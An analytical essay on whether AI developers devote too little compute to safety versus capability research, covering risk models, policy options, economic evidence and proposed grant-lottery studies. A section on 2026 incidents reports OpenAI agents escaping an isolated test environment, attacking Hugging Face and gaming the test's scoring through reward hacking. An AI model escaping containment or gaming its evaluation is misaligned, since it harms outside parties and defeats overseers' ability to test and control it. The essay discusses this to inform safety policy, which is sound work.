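The model comes from one economist's preprint. Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and Gan checked the output.

The assumed 75 percent risk comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, which also supposed that strict risk limits could lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. The twelve-stage schedule that takes compute from customers would leave a risk of 58.1 percent if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and 43.2 percent if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

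The funding threshold is more robust. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same schedule lowers it to 13.8 percent, but the threshold stays at 63.5 percent because it depends only on how the two sources compare. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree about who should give up compute.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In one alternative, the hazard continues from its final level after the takeoff and falls only as safety knowledge grows. The probability of catastrophe is then 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with the safety share fixed at 14.5 percent. A moderate safety programme would therefore no longer prevent many catastrophes, although the threshold rises only to 65.8 percent.

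The developer in the model simply follows the regulator's orders, and its rivals appear only through the 12-month deadline. Judging by the race models, real rivals would respond when one developer slows down. Compute in the model also grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. A real developer that served its customers less might earn less and buy fewer chips, which would slow its capability research too. Taking compute from customers would then differ less from taking it from capability research.

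### Other ways to change the split

A government could require developers to devote a certain share of their compute to safety research, or it could change their incentives and let them choose the share. These policies address different problems, and developers could evade them in different ways.

| Policy | Problem it addresses | Relabelling it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Required share | Developers gain too little from safety research | Capability work described as safety |
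| Tax on capability compute | Developers don't pay for the danger they create | Capability work described as safety or customer service |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders costs developers too little | Little, but companies may avoid recording dangers |
| Subsidy | Rivals and the public get much of the benefit | Ordinary product work described as safety |
| Public compute | Outside researchers can't afford experiments | Capability projects described as safety in applications |
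| Audits | Outsiders can't see how companies use compute | Reports written to satisfy the auditor |

The most direct policy is to require companies to spend a set share of their compute on safety research, but this requires a definition of safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes avoiding much of this difficulty by requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then be paying for work that its competitors could also use. However, companies might avoid safety experiments on their most advanced systems, because publication could reveal how those systems work. The proposal would therefore let auditors approve some redactions.

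Publishing research doesn't make it useful, and a company could fill its quota by running an experiment on ten times as many chips as it needs. Measurement error is another problem if the required share is small. Dean and Larsen's estimate may imply that auditors could misclassify 6 percent of a company's compute, which would be more than an entire 5 percent minimum but only about a quarter of a 25 percent minimum.

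A minimum share of compute for customers can be evaded too. A developer could have another company use its model to produce training data and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy such data or to train on their customers' data.

The plan's example compute shares might also cause more delay than intended. By Gan's formula, a developer that cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would finish the takeoff about 15 months late, beyond the 12-month deadline. The plan would meet the deadline only if safety work also advanced capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that it would, by as much as another 5 percent of compute in capability research, which would reduce the delay to about 10 months.

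A tax on all AI chips, like the one Jones asks about, doesn't require a definition of safety. But it makes safety experiments and serving customers more expensive along with capability research, so the split between capability and safety work may hardly change unless the government spends the revenue on safety. A tax on capability compute alone would change the split more directly, but it would give developers a reason to relabel capability work as something else. Gan also cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers have different beliefs about the risk.

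Liability leaves companies to decide how to prevent harm, so regulators don't have to classify research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Amodei that liability isn't enough on its own, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Liability is weakest for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer.

Even without regulation, companies that build products on a developer's AI model give the developer some reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which these companies bear costs when the AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. In this analysis, competition between them generally raises the developer's investment in safety. Audits and fines raise it further without public money, but they lower profits and could slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both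 safety investment and profits, but they have to be funded.

Much of a subsidy may also go to work that companies would have done anyway. If a company already spends $100 million on safety, a 20 percent subsidy gives it $20 million before it does anything new. Subsidizing only increases in spending would cost less, but companies would have a reason to relabel existing projects as new.

Public compute could support research on topics that companies neglect, and independent researchers would have less reason than companies to hide bad results. But public compute wouldn't give them access to unreleased models. The AI Futures Project proposes letting developers meet part of their safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. These donations would provide similar help without public spending.

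Audits alone don't make safety research more profitable, but without them it would be hard to enforce a tax on capability compute or a required share of compute for safety research. thezvi worries that companies could easily game risk reports, and that audits may lack enforcement power. One of thezvi's examples is Anthropic, which wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping its own separate safety policy.

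The AI Futures Project would prefer a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. A company could stay below it by doing more safety research, progressing more slowly or using a safer design. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press the assessors for low ones, and a monthly limit might not encourage research that takes years to produce results. A separate minimum for safety research could help with the last problem.

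*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that combines risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with limits on speed. WPXI reports that governments would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved accordingly. Such a rule could make safety research more valuable to developers without prescribing its share of compute, since they would need the results before they could train or deploy those models.

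The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes less far. Its signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams check that the controls work, independent auditors assess them, and a board committee oversees the results. According to Gan, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether that compute should come from customers or capability research. Anthropic says in its filing that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so auditors would also need better records to enforce a share for safety research.

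## What evidence could show that the split is or is not optimal

Anyone who claims that the present division of AI research is optimal needs a measure of welfare, a feasible alternative division, and an estimate of how welfare changes when one unit of effort moves between capability and responsibility work. Claims that society does too little or too much responsibility work need the same support.

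The claim that the current split is about right is the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence that moving effort in either direction would do no good. Uncertainty about the value of the next safety project is not evidence that it is worth the same as the capability work it would displace, so it does not justify assuming the split is right until a critic disproves it, as people often do.

Few public claims come close to this standard. Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative split, with a third of budgets going to responsibility work, but don't estimate what the last dollar would achieve. The accelerationist argument about 30,000 safety papers includes neither a welfare measure nor an estimated effect. Jones's spending model includes both, but he had to assume the effect because nobody has measured it.

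### Returns to research in general

Economists have good evidence that research as a whole benefits society. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated two effects that a company's research has on other companies. Those with similar technology can learn from it, while those that sell similar products may lose customers. The economists used patents to measure how similar American companies' technology was, and sales to measure how close they were in the market. They used changes in tax credits to find differences in research spending that didn't just reflect a company's prospects. They estimated that research returned about 55 percent to society and 21 percent to the company that did it.

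This average is as much a reason for more capability research as for more safety research. The study also found that research by smaller firms benefited society less, because they tend to work in niches where few others can use what they learn. Returns therefore differ between kinds of research, and a similar method could in principle compare the returns to safety and capability research.

A study of whether the split is optimal would need a tax credit, or some other outside change, that affected spending on either capability or responsibility work but not both. It would also need to measure different outcomes from those Bloom and colleagues used, such as other companies' productivity and market value, because these wouldn't include most of the benefit to a patient who avoids a dangerous prescription.

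Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the return to research across a whole economy without tracing individual spillovers. (This Jones is not the economist who modelled spending on AI risk.) In effect, they calculated what would happen if the economy stopped all research for one year. It would save its research budget, about 2.7 percent of GDP, but lose a year of growth, which would leave output about 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 1.8 / 0.05 = 36 percent of a year's GDP, or about $13 for each dollar saved.

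This simple version assumes that research causes all growth and pays off immediately. More cautious versions give smaller returns that are still well above the cost.

An average return can't show which kind of research should get more money. Suppose, with invented figures, that society spends $95 on capability research with an average return of $10 per dollar, and $5 on safety research with an average return of $4. The overall average is $9.70. If the last dollar of capability research returns $1.50 and the last dollar of safety research returns $3, society should move money to safety, even though safety has the lower average. If those last-dollar returns were reversed, society should move money to capability research, even if the averages stayed the same.

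### Looking for research that nobody did

Missing research is hard to study because it leaves no papers or patents. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found a way to detect it in cancer trials, where patents reward drugs that companies can test quickly. If patients with a certain cancer usually live for many years, a trial takes a long time to show that a drug extends their lives. The researchers therefore used survival rates to predict trial length and found fewer trials for cancers with longer survival.

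That pattern could mean that those patients need new drugs less, so the researchers made two further comparisons. Regulators have long accepted earlier signs of success for blood cancers, such as blood counts, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. The pattern disappeared for those cancers. It was also weaker for publicly funded trials than for private ones, as we would expect if commercial incentives were part of the cause. The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

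An AI version would start by ranking safety problems by how long it takes to show that a solution works. It would then need something that shortened that time for some problems but not others, as blood counts did, and a new benchmark might do this. If research on a topic jumped after someone released a benchmark for it, while research on similar topics without one did not, slow feedback had probably been holding the topic back. That would support the view that society neglects the topics still without a benchmark. The same result for useful but slow capability research, such as work on rare diseases, would support the view that society neglects capability research in that area.

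Researchers may also write benchmarks for topics that were about to become popular anyway, so the timing of a benchmark's release would have to depend on something else, such as a funder's deadline. A benchmark is useful only if it predicts the real outcome. Nobody can yet check whether a model that passes a test for scheming will behave well when it has real power, whereas doctors can eventually check whether patients with better blood counts lived longer. Scores on many safety benchmarks also correlate with capability.

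The largest gap is at the last step, where missing research is converted into harm. Budish and colleagues could use survival data to convert it into lost years of life. A record of wrongly refused loans might serve a similar purpose for fairness research, but no such record exists for catastrophes that haven't happened.

### How far money moves researchers

Even if safety research has the higher return, policymakers have to persuade researchers to do it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) measured how much money this takes in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites grant applications on a specified topic. Myers compared these topics with scientists' earlier work to see how far they would shift their research for a chance at a grant. Even a small shift required substantial expected funding. But the extra cost may have been worth paying, because the scientists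 who pursued these grants were more productive.

The more that is lost in moving resources between capability and responsibility work, the stronger the case for leaving the division close to where it is, as Pigou's qualification about such moves implies. Measuring this loss would not show whether the new work is more valuable than the old.

AI researchers may switch topics more easily than medical scientists, who often depend on specialised laboratories. The surge in safety papers at machine-learning conferences came mostly from outside the known safety organisations and funders. But many of the new authors may have been students choosing their first topic, who had little to give up.

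Several past events resemble an experiment, although none is as good as Myers's:

- **A funding shock.** The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its philanthropic arm, a large funder of AI safety, couldn't pay many grants it had promised. The cause had nothing to do with the quality of the research, which is useful. Unfortunately, OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and other funders rescued some of the projects.
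- **Grant competitions.** Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers could show how far a grant moves people out of capability work, as well as whether safety displaces ethics research. But it requires the scores of rejected applicants, which funders rarely publish.
- **Compute awards.** A lottery for public computing time could show whether it draws researchers into safety. OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team is a poor substitute, because the team also lost its leaders and outsiders never saw the allocations.

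No published estimate from any of these seems to show how much money it takes to move an AI researcher from capability to safety work, let alone what society gains from the move.

### What researchers think

Surveys are the most direct evidence of what researchers would change. In four of them, people who had published at leading AI venues said whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time.

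| Survey | Venues | Responses | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 (21%) | 47% |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML | 524 (17%) | 68% |
| 2023 | Six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | 70% |
| December 2024 | The same six | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 72% |

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), who report the 2019 figure in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a change in wording may explain part of the rise since 2016. The 2016 survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risk beyond what better capabilities already achieve. The 2019 survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A project like InstructGPT fits the 2019 description much more easily.

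But wording can't explain the whole trend. According to its *FAQ*, the research group AI Impacts has kept the questions in its survey series almost identical since the first survey in 2016, yet support was far higher in the 2023 survey. The 2023 results are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The newest results, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

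Most people who received these surveys didn't answer, so the results could be misleading if researchers concerned about safety were more likely to reply. In 2024, 72 percent of those who replied wanted safety to have more priority. Support among everyone invited would fall below half only if fewer than about 48 percent of those who didn't reply felt the same way. A gap that large between the two groups is possible but would need explaining.

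AI Impacts took some precautions against overrepresenting people who favor safety research. Its 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and many respondents were paid. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10.3 percent said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them would lower support for it in 2023 only from 70 to about 67 percent.

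The samples differ from the field in other ways. Respondents in 2019 were more likely to work at universities than people who didn't reply, and had somewhat less influential publication records, although Zhang and colleagues found no worrying level of bias overall. Researchers at frontier developers know the most about how unpublished work is divided, but Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably underrepresents them because their companies publish less.

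Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how AI Impacts asked about human extinction. That question is different from the one about research priorities, but wording can affect the answers in these surveys. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

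The larger problem is that the question about safety doesn't mention what would have to give way, so respondents can say they want more safety research without having decided what else to cut. They may also have very different ideas of how much safety research there is now.

People can want more safety research without wanting slower progress. In the 2024 survey, 34 percent of respondents preferred a faster global pace of AI development, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. If the answers about safety research and about pace represent the same group, at least 35 percent must have wanted both more safety research and the same or faster progress.

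Opinion may have shifted since the incidents of 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in early October, in which nearly 40 percent wanted slower development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause. The sample is small, and the questions were about the speed of development rather than the division of research.

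A better survey would ask researchers to choose between specific projects with the same budget. *Expert Survey* (2025) comes closer to this by asking researchers to rate 105 areas of safety and security research on importance and tractability. The survey was motivated by the problem that nobody knows which areas reduce risk most per unit of effort, and ratings by researchers in the same field can't fully solve that. Their ratings can help decide which research to test, but they don't measure how much it actually reduces risk.

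### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it.

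The breach shows that agents can harm an outside company without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence that society does too little safety research, since even the best division of effort would leave some accidents, just as the right amount of spending on road safety leaves some crashes.

It also matters whether new research would have been the cheapest way to prevent the breach. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the OpenAI researchers who ran the test didn't know about the attack while it was happening, and the investigations found gaps in the company's testing procedures. Better isolation and an alarm for unusual traffic, both known precautions, would probably have prevented the breach more cheaply than new research, though we can't be sure without testing them against the same agents.

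The agents' focus on the score is a form of reward hacking, a problem researchers have worked on for a decade without solving. Isolation can't protect a customer whose agent needs the internet to book flights or repair a website.

Suppose, with invented figures, that better isolation costs $5 million a year and prevents $50 million a year of damage from tests, while research to make agents less fixated on scores costs $200 million. If the research prevented only the $10 million a year of test damage that isolation missed, it would take 20 years to pay for itself. If it also prevented $300 million a year of damage to customers, it would pay for itself in less than a year. The case for the research therefore depends much more on how agents behave in ordinary use than on the breach itself.

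Developers could answer part of this question by replaying incidents in a simulated network. They would run the same agents with the original safeguards, then with better isolation, better monitoring, or different training, and compare the cost and the number of escapes. If known precautions stopped nearly all escapes, the incidents would support stricter practice or stronger liability more than they would support additional research. If agents often defeated precautions that competent engineers had installed, that would support more research. If escapes became rare and did little damage even with cheap precautions, that would strengthen the case that society is too cautious.

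Expert judgement provides some evidence about how much known precautions could reduce risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the likely severity of different AI risks, both as things stand and if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 as things stand, compared with 5 if those efforts were made.

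The experts expect known and affordable measures to help a lot, but not enough. The five remaining risks include weapons and cyberattacks, where safety research might help, but also environmental harm, inequality and the concentration of power, where laws may matter more. These are also estimates, and the definition of catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion, which are far less severe than extinction.

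### A study that could change the answer

A public science funder could test part of the question with a lottery. It would ask research groups to submit two proposals of equal cost, one for safety and one for capability, and have reviewers remove the weak ones. It would then divide 300 groups at random:

- 100 would receive $200,000 for their safety project immediately.
- 100 would receive $200,000 for their capability project immediately.
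- 100 would wait three years and then receive $200,000 for their safety project.

Comparing the groups that get a safety grant immediately with those that wait would show what extra safety money achieves. Comparing the immediately funded safety groups with the capability groups would show the effect of moving a unit of effort from one kind of work to the other. Pigou's condition requires this second comparison, which many grant lotteries would lack. The programme would cost $60 million, slightly more than Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

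Groups still waiting for grants might benefit from methods published by the groups funded early, which would make safety research look less valuable than it is. The funder could reduce this problem by also staggering grants by topic. For example, it could fund 20 of 40 narrow safety topics, chosen at random, in the first year and the other 20 in the fourth, and look for changes across each topic as a whole.

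Paper counts would be a poor outcome, since a safety grant will almost certainly produce safety papers. The study should measure:

- **Failures prevented.** An independent team would apply each method to models that its inventors had never seen, using secret tests. For fairness projects, the team could count how many people a lender or employer would no longer wrongly reject.
- **Use.** The funder would check whether developers, hospitals or banks had adopted the method after three and five years, and whether it still worked.
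- **Oversight.** Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking cases where AI systems subvert controls, and looking back at how well people's oversight worked. Organisations that adopted a method could report both.
- **Capability spillovers.** The independent team would also measure how much each method raised scores on capability tests, or cut the compute needed to reach the same score. The funder would check whether developers used it to build stronger models.
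- **Displacement.** Each group would report what its members and new recruits had worked on before, so that the funder could tell a real change of direction from a new label.

The results then have to be put in the same unit. Suppose the average safety grant prevents $3 million of harm, while its capability spillovers bring $0.4 million of benefit and add $0.9 million of risk. Its net value is $2.5 million. The average capability grant brings $2.4 million of benefit and adds $0.6 million of risk, for a net value of $1.8 million. Moving one grant from capability to safety would then gain society $0.7 million. Ignoring spillovers and added risk would give a similar gain of $0.6 million in this example, but larger spillovers could turn the gain into a loss.

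The funder should publish the values it assigns to harm and risk before the results come in, along with several alternatives. Readers who give more weight to poor people, or who think catastrophe is less likely, could then see whether their own assumptions would change the conclusion.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Safety grants are clearly worth more, after counting spillovers | Society does too little safety research of this kind |
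| Capability grants are clearly worth more | Society does too much |
| The two are worth almost the same, with little uncertainty | The division is about right for groups like these |
| The estimates are too uncertain to separate | None of the three positions |
| Safety methods work but few organisations use them | Stronger incentives to adopt safety methods before funding more of them |
| Safety groups mostly continue their old work under a new name | Better targeting, since the money didn't move much effort |

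The study would quite likely be inconclusive. Suppose 10 percent of capability projects and 25 percent of safety projects lead to a method that prevents failures in real use. With 100 groups on each side, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 10 and 15 percent, it would need almost 700 groups on each side for the same chance. A few very successful projects could also account for most of the value, which would make the averages even less certain.

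The lottery would provide little evidence about frontier developers, whose projects use far more compute and unreleased models. A developer could run its own version by giving extra chips to a random half of its safety teams for six months and to the other half for the next six, taking the chips from randomly chosen capability teams. It could then compare how many serious failures each safety team found and fixed before a release, and how much the capability teams slowed down. Chan and colleagues also suggest randomised trials that compare people with AI systems on research tasks. These could show whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capability research, which is currently unclear.

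Outsiders would need enough data to check the result of a developer's trial. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for their redacted assessment, and that such access still depends on the company's permission. For people to believe its trial, a developer would have to register the design in advance and let the evaluators publish the main results, whatever they were.

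Neither trial could directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. A safety method that halves how often agents escape in simulations may also halve the risk of losing control of a much stronger system, or it may do nothing because that system fails in a different way. To reduce this uncertainty, the independent team could test old methods on each new generation of models. A method that keeps working as models get stronger deserves more weight in the calculation than one that worked only on earlier models.
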